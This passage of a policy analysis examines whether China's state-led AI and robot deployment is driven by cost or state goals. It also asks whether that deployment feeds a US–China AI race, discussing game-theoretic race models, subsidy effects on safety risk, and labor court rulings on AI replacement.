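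The American military comes closest to the Chinese approach. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened a platform with commercial chatbots to about three million personnel, and in its January 2026 strategy it told officials to make new models available within 30 days of public release. Like the June 2026 notice in China, the strategy sets a deadline for deployment before anyone knows how useful each system will be. But it applies only to the government's own workforce, while China's quotas apply to provinces and commercial companies.

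American policy on robots is inconsistent. The 2025 tax law makes all equipment cheaper, and the Action Plan asks officials to work with robot makers on supply problems. But in September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots threaten national security, a step that can lead to tariffs. If the robot arm is a third of a system's cost, a 25% tariff on it would make the system about 8% more expensive. That would offset part of the tax break and discourage automation in order to help domestic robot makers.

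South Korea sets adoption targets and subsidizes the firms that adopt. In late 2023 its government set a target of a million robots in use by 2030, and in 2024 it set a goal of raising the share of factories using AI-run production from 5% to 40%, also by 2030. It has also long paid up to half the cost when smaller manufacturers install smart-factory systems, a far higher rate than the average Chinese robot subsidy. Korean wages are high enough to justify many of these machines without subsidies, so a larger share of the money than in China probably goes to firms that would have automated anyway.

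India subsidizes the supply of AI more than its use. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission set out to provide 10,000 of the specialized chips that run AI and later made more than 38,000 available. It pays up to 40% of the rental cost for eligible startups, researchers and public bodies.

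## Whether advanced AI will be deployed for profit or for state goals

The Chinese government set quotas for humanoid robots when few factories had a commercial reason to buy one. AI software is easier for firms to adopt because they can rent it by use, start with little capital and stop at any time, and the price of a given level of ability falls every year. If renting an agent soon costs far less than paying any worker, firms in both China and the United States will adopt agents without official encouragement. If agents stay unreliable, or the computing power to run them stays scarce, governments will have more say over who uses them and for what.

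### An agent and a clerk

Suppose a clerk takes 15 minutes to check a supplier's invoice against the order and enter it in the accounts. At the pay used in the robot examples, $60,000 a year in the United States and $15,000 in China, that work costs $7.50 and $1.88. Now an agent does the task, a clerk spends two minutes checking each result, and one time in ten the clerk has to redo the work from the start. Each invoice then takes 3.5 minutes of human time instead of 15. The firm saves money when:

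computing cost per task < hourly pay × hours of work saved

The 11.5 minutes saved are worth $5.75 in the United States and $1.44 in China. If the computing costs $3 per task, the American firm uses the agent and the Chinese firm keeps its clerk.

That difference would not last long. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the saving per invoice changes as follows:

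| | Computing cost per task | Saving in the United States | Saving in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $3.00 | 37% | None (costs 83% more) |
| After one year | $0.23 | 74% | 64% |
| After two years | $0.02 | 76% | 76% |

After two years the wage no longer affects the decision, because nearly all the remaining cost is the clerk's checking time, and China's lower wages reduce that cost as well as the cost of doing the work by hand. The decision then depends only on whether the agent saves time. If checking took five minutes and the clerk had to redo two-thirds of the invoices, the agent would save nothing in either country, however little the computing cost.

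The delay that a wage gap causes is easy to calculate:

delay in years = ln(wage ratio) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

If wages differ fourfold and the price of software falls 13-fold a year, low wages would delay the software's adoption by about six and a half months. Robot prices in China have fallen only about 6.5% a year, and at that pace the same wage gap would delay the adoption of robots by about 21 years.

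The 13-fold figure may be too high for this purpose. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which lengthens the delay to between seven and ten months. It also found that running the newest models becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. A firm that processes invoices can keep using an old model and pay less each year, but a firm whose work needs the best model available cannot. The best models also still fall short on many jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six of them on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee.

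Chinese firms can also rent cheaper models. The newsletter China Innovation Watch reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 cost about one twenty-fifth as much to run at scale as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That difference would more than offset a fourfold wage gap, though the two models were not equally capable.

The example leaves out the cost of connecting an agent to a firm's records and retraining its staff. Much of that cost is local wages, so it is also lower in China. Replacing workers with machines is harder there. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* describes a Chinese clothing manufacturer whose automated line sat idle because it cost too much to start up, while experienced workers made better clothes.

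### What the adoption surveys measure

If cost determines when firms adopt AI, American firms should have adopted it first and Chinese firms should now be catching up. Surveys cannot yet confirm this because they count different things.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey that asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a supplement to that survey and also weights firms by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, adds a survey of workers, and NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports answers from chief executives and senior finance managers. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) relies on annual filings, which American companies cannot legally use to make materially false statements.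 For China, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives an official figure for manufacturers.

| What the figure counts | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks, December 2025 to May 2026 | US | 17–20% |
| Firms using AI, weighted by employees, winter of 2025–26 | US | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 | US | 41% |
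| Firms using AI, according to their executives, winter of 2025–26 | US | 78% |
| S&P 500 companies with AI deep in their business processes, 2025 | US | 11% |
| Manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan that had adopted AI, end of 2025 | China | Over 30% |

Estimates of AI use by American businesses range from 11% to 78% for roughly the same period. Davis et al. found a nearly tenfold gap between the Census estimate for 2024 and a paid online survey of executives. They note that people paid to take surveys may not be executives, while Census respondents may not know what their firm uses. The Census share has kept rising and reached a quarter of businesses by December 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

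The Chinese figure covers only firms above a certain size, so the closest American equivalent is probably the employee-weighted figure of 32%. By that comparison, the two countries are about level. American use is concentrated in information, finance and professional services, so Chinese manufacturers may be ahead of American ones. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) says that AI adoption by Chinese firms "far outpaces" adoption by American ones, but none of these surveys shows that for the whole economy.

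China Innovation Watch cites a much higher estimate from the market research firm IDC, which found that AI penetration in Chinese industry rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a year. A fivefold rise in one year probably reflects a change in what IDC counted. The 47.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the official figure of just over 30%.

The cleanest comparison is in the 2026 white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which asked firms in four countries the same question, though about company policy rather than actual use. In China, 95% of respondents said their company's policy was to use generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, compared with 83% in the United States, 82% in Germany and 69% in Japan. China's figure was already 93% in the previous year's survey, which covered the Japanese fiscal year ending in March 2025, before the State Council launched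 AI Plus. Chinese companies were therefore keen on AI before the campaign, though earlier state plans may have encouraged them.

Individuals choose AI tools under less state pressure than companies do, and a larger share of people use generative AI in the United States than in China. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025 (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). China Innovation Watch puts that at 42.8% of people, compared with 54.6% in the United States.

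### What governments choose for themselves

A government has more direct control over how companies use AI when it owns them, buys from them or supplies their computing power. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs SASAC, told the central SOEs it oversees to supply computing infrastructure and promote AI across industries. He framed this as a matter of their "political stance", according to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026). A company that hears this from its owner may install AI without checking whether it saves money.

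State-owned enterprises (SOEs) are also under pressure to hire. Stephen G. notes that some regions require recent graduates to make up at least half of new hires at SOEs, and quotes a Bank of America economist who expects SOEs to keep cushioning the job market. An SOE that buys AI but keeps its staff to meet both demands will count as an adopter in surveys while saving nothing on wages. No study appears to have compared AI use at SOEs with use at similar private firms, so it is unclear how often this happens.

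Many government tasks have no market price, so a wage comparison cannot determine, for example, how much AI a state uses to watch its citizens. The AI Plus text, which Geopolitechs translated, calls for AI in public services, public tenders, disaster prevention, policing and control of the internet.

Within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, local governments in China announced that they were using it, and Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" for tasks such as checking documents. Officials may have wanted to show enthusiasm for a national success. But DeepSeek had also published the model for anyone to run without a license fee, so an office trying only to save money would have made the same choice.

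Public employees elsewhere use AI widely without a national target. In the survey behind *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 70% of public-sector workers in the United States used generative AI, as did 65% in the European Union and 55% in the United Kingdom. The survey ran online with an unrepresentative sample, so the true shares are probably lower.

### Chips

Beijing most clearly overrides cost in its choice of chips. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, reports that the Chinese government cited security concerns when it told its largest AI firms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, not to buy chips from the American company Nvidia. The instruction would have been unnecessary if those firms had preferred Chinese chips.

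Washington has also restricted this trade by progressively tightening controls on sales of advanced chips to China, which leaves Chinese firms with less computing power. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not national totals.

Chip controls delay the automation of any single task less than one might expect. If they doubled the cost of computing in China, and prices there still fell 13-fold a year, the Chinese firm in the invoice example would start using agents about three months later. If they raised the cost tenfold, the delay would be about 11 months. But Chinese prices may fall more slowly, because some of the decline comes from newer chips that China cannot buy.

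Epoch found that the number of agents the world can run at once grew 4.6-fold in a year, and a country with too few chips cannot keep up. When computing power is scarce, somebody has to decide who gets it. In China that would often be the state, because AI Plus calls for a nationwide computing network and SASAC wants state-owned enterprises to supply much of the infrastructure. American chip controls may therefore give Beijing more influence over how Chinese firms use AI than it would have if chips were plentiful.

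### Ding and the diffusion deficit

A state that wants AI used throughout its economy needs thousands of ordinary firms to use it well. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that China is good at this. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries pull ahead more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, across many industries than by inventing them or dominating the industry that makes them. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States used computers in more of its economy, partly because it trained more people who could install and adapt them.

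Ding calls China's weakness a "diffusion deficit". China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its firms use new technology. If Ding is right, certifying 1,000 industrial agents will not help much, because most firms lack staff who can adapt an agent to the firm's work.

China has spread some technologies very fast, including electric vehicles and mobile payments. Mobile payments reached nearly the whole country between 2015 and 2018, and Geopolitechs expects AI to spread in the same way. These examples do not refute Ding, because people can pay by phone or buy an electric car without reorganizing a business. Robots are a better counterexample, because factories must redesign their production lines around them, and Chinese factories use more robots than their wages predict.

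Applied to AI, the thesis implies that China should do well with chatbots on phones and badly with agents inside companies. There are hints of the reverse in the surveys, where China trails the United States in individual use but appears about level in use by firms. However, the surveys barely measure how deeply firms use AI. Only 11% of S&P 500 companies have integrated it deeply, and there is no comparable figure for China. Agents could also weaken the thesis by doing some of the engineers' work, such as writing the code that connects the agents to a firm's records.

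### Governments that slow AI down

Officials in Dongguan once counted the number of workers replaced by machines as a sign of success, but Chinese courts now punish employers for similar replacements. The legal dispute concerns a provision of the Labor Contract Law that lets a firm end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances".

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
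| Beijing, published December 2025 | A tech company replaced a map data collector's department with AI | Unlawful; 791,815 yuan |
| Hangzhou, published April 2026 | An AI company offered a quality supervisor 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, then fired him when he refused | Unlawful; compensation above the 311,695 yuan offered |
| Guangzhou, published June 2026 | A tech company dismissed a graphic designer with 41,000 yuan in severance | Unlawful; a further 35,000 yuan |

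In the Hangzhou case, the court said that a major change typically means something like a relocation or merger, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The Beijing arbitrators reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI, whereas a major change has to be unforeseeable, like a natural disaster or a change of policy. Oddly, a company that the state orders to automate might therefore have a better defense than one that automates to save money.

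These rulings in effect add a cost to replacing people. Chinese severance is roughly one month's pay for each year of service, and twice that for an unlawful dismissal. A firm that replaces a clerk of ten years with an AI agent that costs almost nothing recovers the severance in about 10 months if the dismissal is lawful, or 20 if it is unlawful. The payback time again doesn't depend on the wage, because the wage determines both the severance and the saving. Severance can be the largest up-front cost of replacing a worker with software, much as the purchase price is for a robot.

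Firms can get around limits on dismissal by using short-term contracts or agency workers, or by waiting for people to leave. At the 31% yearly quit rate in Cheng and colleagues' factory survey, about half of a workforce would leave within two years without any dismissals, though recent hires probably leave faster than long-serving staff. Eli Friedman of Cornell University told Michigan Public that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously. Still, the courts designated the Hangzhou ruling a model for later cases, according to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026).

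The central government has become more cautious too. In March 2026, Shujing He of the consultancy Plenum said in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that spreading AI appeared to be a higher priority than preventing job losses. But the State Council's June employment plan orders research into an early-warning system for jobs at risk from AI. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan* stresses that nothing in the plan exists yet. According to Huang in *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, the plan also favors stable employment in labor-intensive industries.

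Chinese guidelines from October 2026 tell officials to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labor-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They also encourage companies to warn employees before deploying AI on a large scale. Firms seeking profit would often start in labor-intensive work, where they can save the most on wages, so state and commercial goals conflict most directly there. With nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 unable to find a job in June 2026, the government has reason to accept slower adoption in these industries.

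Other countries also protect jobs from automation. In 2019, seven years before the similar Hangzhou case, a Spanish labor court ruled that a company could not use automation to justify dismissing an accounts clerk whose work a software bot had taken over. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated port equipment. India's transport minister has said the country will not allow driverless cars because drivers would lose their jobs. Lü Guoquan, a senior Chinese trade union official, has pointed to Spain, South Korea and Japan as models for measures such as a 30% limit on the share of workers in one position that a firm may replace.

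### Timing and direction

States may change when and where firms use AI more than how much of it they eventually use. Purchase subsidies for robots seem mostly to have brought purchases forward. The effect should be smaller for AI software. A voucher that halves a firm's computing costs brings the break-even date forward by only about three months if prices fall 13-fold a year. Severance for an unlawful dismissal can delay the payoff by more than a year, so a government can probably slow the adoption of AI software more easily than speed it up.

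State direction is likely to have longer-lasting effects. Switching will be expensive for a firm that has built its systems around Huawei chips, even after the order that led it to use them has lapsed. Investors also seem to follow official priorities. China Innovation Watch reports that robotics took 38.2% of Chinese AI venture capital in 2025, when few humanoid robots did useful work. Private investors may expect robots to be profitable, but state-backed funds supply much of the country's venture capital.

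This view fits the evidence best for commercial software. It fits less well where the state is the only user, as in policing, or where it bans a technology outright, as India's minister proposes for driverless cars. In those cases, a government can change the total for as long as it likes.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

Computing vouchers offer the clearest test, because they expire. The 2027 deadline for AI Plus and the October guidelines create others.

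| What to observe | If cost decides | If states decide | If states mainly change timing and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after a voucher ends | Continues | Collapses | Dips, then recovers within a year |
| SOEs and similar private firms | No lasting gap | SOEs stay well ahead | SOEs lead at first, then private firms catch up |
| Use around the end of 2027 | Grows smoothly | Jumps, then falls back | Jumps, then grows more slowly for a while |
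| Staffing in protected industries | Falls as fast as elsewhere | Holds up | Falls a year or two later |

Official penetration rates cannot show whether firms deploy AI for profit or for state goals. The rates have no published definition, so a firm that tried an agent once could count as much as one that relies on it daily. Spending on AI is a poor guide too, because prices are falling 13-fold a year and a firm could double its use while paying less than a sixth as much. To find out, cities that hand out vouchers would need to record how many tasks each firm's agents complete, before the voucher runs out and for at least a year afterward.

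## Whether state-led deployment feeds a technology race

American companies and politicians cite Chinese AI and robot programs as reasons to hurry. They describe a technology race, in which each side gains from being first and may accept more risk to get there. Whether China's deployment programs feed such a race depends on the goal, which could be building the most capable AI or using AI widely.

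### Building AI and using it

Most warnings about a race concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, these warnings rest on the belief that the first country to build AGI wins a permanent strategic advantage. If so, coming second is worth almost nothing, and a government has reason to spend whatever it takes to be first and to slow its rival down.

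Others doubt that winning would bring such a large advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner would dominate completely. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals learn from new models by copying and reverse-engineering them. A country that races ahead may therefore speed up its competitors.

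Being first matters less in a contest to use AI widely than in one to build the most capable AI. A factory in Ohio that plans its maintenance with AI loses little when a factory in Guangdong does the same, though it may face a cheaper competitor. Late adopters also pay far less for the same AI capability. If Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading technologies through their economies, the stakes are high, but that process takes decades. The risks of deployment are also more local. A faulty AI system in a Chinese factory mostly harms people in China, while a country that lost control of a very capable AI could harm everyone.

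The two contests overlap in export markets, where switching suppliers is costly. The White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is a contest over whose technology gets used, though officials describe it in the language of the race to AGI.

### Why competitors cut corners

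*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of *n* teams racing to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

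A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds that amount of risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

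*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If the result is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Safety falls with more rivals and with more enmity. It rises with μ, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 1, which makes skill and corner-cutting equally important:

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
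|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous in this model because a team that sees a close rival has reason to take risks. Later work suggests this result may not hold generally. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

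The race to build AGI and the contest to use AI can be compared by their enmity, or how bad each side thinks it would be for the other to win. A government that regards a rival's AGI as a catastrophe has an enmity near 1. In a contest over use, the loser still gets most of the benefit, so the enmity might be 0.1. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 10% at an enmity of 0.1. A program to put AI into factories therefore adds little danger by itself, but it adds a lot if a rival government sees it as a step toward domination.

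### A rival that is only a little behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, which choose once. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may advance by chance in each period. It can wait, deploy a cautious version of the technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the highest level can deploy without risk, so both gain if both wait.

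A state that is far behind tends to wait, because it would probably lose even if it gambled. A state that is only a little behind may gamble if enmity is high, and the danger then falls once it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state is weak, a close race is more dangerous than a clear lead. American chip controls hold Chinese labs back and Chinese subsidies help them catch up, so either policy could reduce or increase the danger.

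Making a technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3. If the most powerful version causes a disaster in more than about 20% of attempts, neither state deploys it until it is safe. Below about 17%, both deploy it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, although further improvements would eventually lower it.

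Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder version of this among AI companies. When safety research becomes more productive, the companies race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

### Which subsidies add risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model subsidies directly. Each competitor buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance:

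performance = *B* × (computing for development)^β

safety = *A* × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 11 is 11 chances of no disaster for every chance of one. A competitor's probability of winning is its share of total performance. The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly more computing improves the result. θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more powerful.

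When the competitors are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α ÷ β and more likely if θ is above it. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. When each competitor then doubles both kinds of computing, safety rises 19% if θ is 0.5, but falls 16% if θ is 1.5 because the extra safety work does not make up for the systems' greater power. Jensen and colleagues checked this rule by solving the model for many sets of values, not by a general proof. They note that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does, so nobody knows which side of the threshold real AI is on.

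Increasing a subsidy that goes only to the leader usually makes a disaster more likely at first, but a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes. The other competitors then have almost no chance of winning, and the leader can spend its cheap computing on safety.

This result assumes that the leader wants only to win. A leader that also values more capable AI for its own sake may keep pushing. The result also assumes that nobody else can match the subsidy, which is unrealistic for the United States and China. A government also can't simply back the more careful competitor, since Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces safety.

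**A worked example.** Suppose two equal states compete under these formulas. Winning is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster costs each state 1. Let α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and *A* ÷ *B* = 11. Each state then spends equally on development and safety. It has a 1-in-12 chance of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them does is 16%. The table shows what happens when governments halve the price of computing for one purpose or for both, and the two states adjust to each other:

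| Subsidy | First state's chance of winning the race | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16.0% |
| First state halves the price of computing for development | 56% | 17.1% |
| Both states do so | 50% | 18.6% |
| First state halves the price of computing for safety | 52% | 14.8% |
| Both states do so | 50% | 13.5% |
| Both states halve the price of all computing | 50% | 16.0% |

Subsidies for development raise the risk and subsidies for safety reduce it, whether one state pays or both do. If a rival copies a development subsidy, the first state loses its lead and the risk rises further.

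A disaster can become more likely even when both states spend more on safety. This happens when both subsidize development, because each buys 14% more computing for safety but 61% more for development. When both subsidize safety, each buys 73% more computing for safety and 19% more for development. Development speeds up here too, because the prize is worth more effort when a disaster is less likely to destroy it.

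The harm from a development subsidy depends on θ being positive. If more powerful systems were easier to make safe, faster development would reduce the risk.

A subsidy for safety alone would be hard to run, since companies use the same chips for safety and other AI work and could relabel other spending as safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares subsidies with audits and fines. Subsidies raise safety investment and profits but cost public money. Audits and fines require no extra public money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow its spread.

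### From deployment to more capable AI

Most of China's AI subsidies pay firms to use AI. These subsidies can still help build more capable AI, because a factory that rents more AI gives model companies more revenue to spend on training.

The subsidies look small next to what large technology companies plan to spend. In Shanghai's Minhang district, companies working on embodied AI can claim up to 5 million yuan a year toward computing. If 1,000 companies each received the maximum, their suppliers would take in about $750 million a year. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. Even if the suppliers' $750 million were all profit, it would equal only about 4% of Alibaba's annual investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion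 in 2026.

Deployment also takes chips away from research, since in Gan's model a chip that serves customers is not available for both. Chinese labs are already short of computing power, which Brookings attributes to American export controls and limited capital. A campaign that uses more Chinese chips to serve customers may therefore slow the development of new models at first. American companies can more easily use their revenue to buy more chips.

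Data from deployment probably helps robots most. A recording of a humanoid plugging in a battery connector teaches a robot to handle objects but is of little use to a model that writes software. But Transformer reports that Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, the humanoid campaign also contributes to building AGI.

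A government may also keep paying when a company would give up. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a subsidy covering half of a company's costs has the same effect as halving the price of its computing, so it could make a disaster more or less likely. But companies are also willing to spend heavily on an uncertain prize. The four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 37 times what Alibaba plans to invest in a year.

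The companies in Gan's model race even though it includes no governments. Three labs competing for commercial leadership put half of their computing into research and get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. Under a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% with the race and 6% with the rule. Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario. If the risk with the race is 25% instead, the rule reduces it to about 4%. Private competition is therefore enough to produce a dangerous race in the model, and subsidies for deployment are at most an additional cause.

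### How rivals copy subsidies

A subsidy in one country can spread to another when advocates there cite it as a reason to adopt their own. ITIF cited its estimate that China has a 12-fold lead in robots, adjusted for wages, when it asked Congress for the 10% tax credit, three times the funding for a federal program that helps manufacturers, and a robotics center in Pittsburgh. In October 2025, ITIF proposed that President Trump give an annual White House award to the firms that had done best at installing robots and shame executives who had not invested in automation.

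The credit would have had a modest effect. It would have cut the payback period by a tenth, or about six weeks for a $250,000 system that saves $216,000 a year in wages. Most of the money would have gone to firms that were already close to buying.

Six months after ITIF proposed the award, the International Federation of Robotics' correction reduced the wage-adjusted gap from 12-fold to roughly threefold. A threefold gap may still interest policymakers, but it is a much weaker reason for alarm.

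ITIF's other argument, that buyers of equipment capture only part of its benefits, survives the correction, but it gives no reason to match China.

It is unclear whether the comparison changed American policy. ITIF had also complained about the loss of the immediate deduction for equipment, which the 2025 tax law restored, but many people support business tax cuts for reasons unrelated to Chinese robots.

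AI Plus could mislead foreign governments in the same way. Beijing has not published a definition of the program's 2027 target, so it may announce success even if the way firms work has changed little. Advocates elsewhere could then ask for subsidies to close a gap that comes mostly from how Beijing defines the target.

### Whether China is racing

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calling the idea of a US-China race for global dominance in significant regards "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies, and that many promoters of the Chinese threat gain investment or lighter regulation from promoting it. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that Beijing has not made AGI a national target and shows no sign of a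 crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb.

A Transformer article that draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh gives examples of companies using the threat of Chinese competition. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a crash program for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". These examples show that some people had a motive to exaggerate the threat, but it could still be real.

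China's published plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 2026 five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious compared with its many commitments to spreading AI. Transformer also found no concerted government effort to centralize computing power, as a state-led AGI program would need to do. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were more focused on several other AI races, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI.

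In September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Later that month, Xi Jinping told him at the White House that the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that humans must keep control of the technology, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. After the summit, Trump refused to slow development, saying that "we're leading China by a lot" and that a leader does not open up to its rival, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

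The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House calls the dialogue "Super Intelligence" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the name is not evidence that either side is pursuing AGI.

By 2026, talk of a race with China had political support of its own, which complicates the claim that companies drive it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had come to support a coordinated slowdown, while Trump resisted it to stay ahead of China.

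Some American officials and analysts think China is racing. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, asked why Beijing was so desperate for American chips and concluded that the United States must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. But a government that wants AI in every factory also needs chips, so China's demand for them does not show whether it is racing.

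Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is weakest on what China would do with more resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these limits are the main reason Beijing focuses on wide use, that focus could change once Chinese chips improve. Official plans would also not mention a secret military project, although one large enough to compete with American companies would be hard to hide.

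*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that American talk of a race could also persuade China to join one. The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that week, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails, according to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was there. That is one anecdote, and Beijing's plans have not visibly changed since. If Beijing began to concentrate scarce chips in a few laboratories at the expense of ordinary users, that would be much better evidence of a race to AGI than its targets for humanoids and agents.

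## What state-led deployment does to safety standards

In models of a technology race, each competitor chooses its own precautions. Governments can also set safety standards, which are written requirements, binding or voluntary, meant to limit harm from a product or system. In China, the government that writes these standards also sets deployment targets, buys many of the machines and owns some of the companies that make or use them.

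### The worry and the reply

The worry that deadlines will override safety rests on four claims:

1. One government holds every role. The "AI + Manufacturing" plan is an example. The ministries that promote AI signed it, and so did SASAC, which owns the central SOEs. So did the Cyberspace Administration of China and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which police AI services and product safety.
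2. Officials gain more from machines installed before a deadline than from accidents that never happen.
3. A regulator inside the same hierarchy cannot hold up a project that its superiors want.
4. People whom a project harms have little chance of stopping it through courts, newspapers or elections.

The second claim follows partly from how long officials stay in a post. Suppose that skipping a six-month test raises a system's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3%. The shortcut adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of an accident during an official's three-year posting, and about 27 points over the system's 20-year life.

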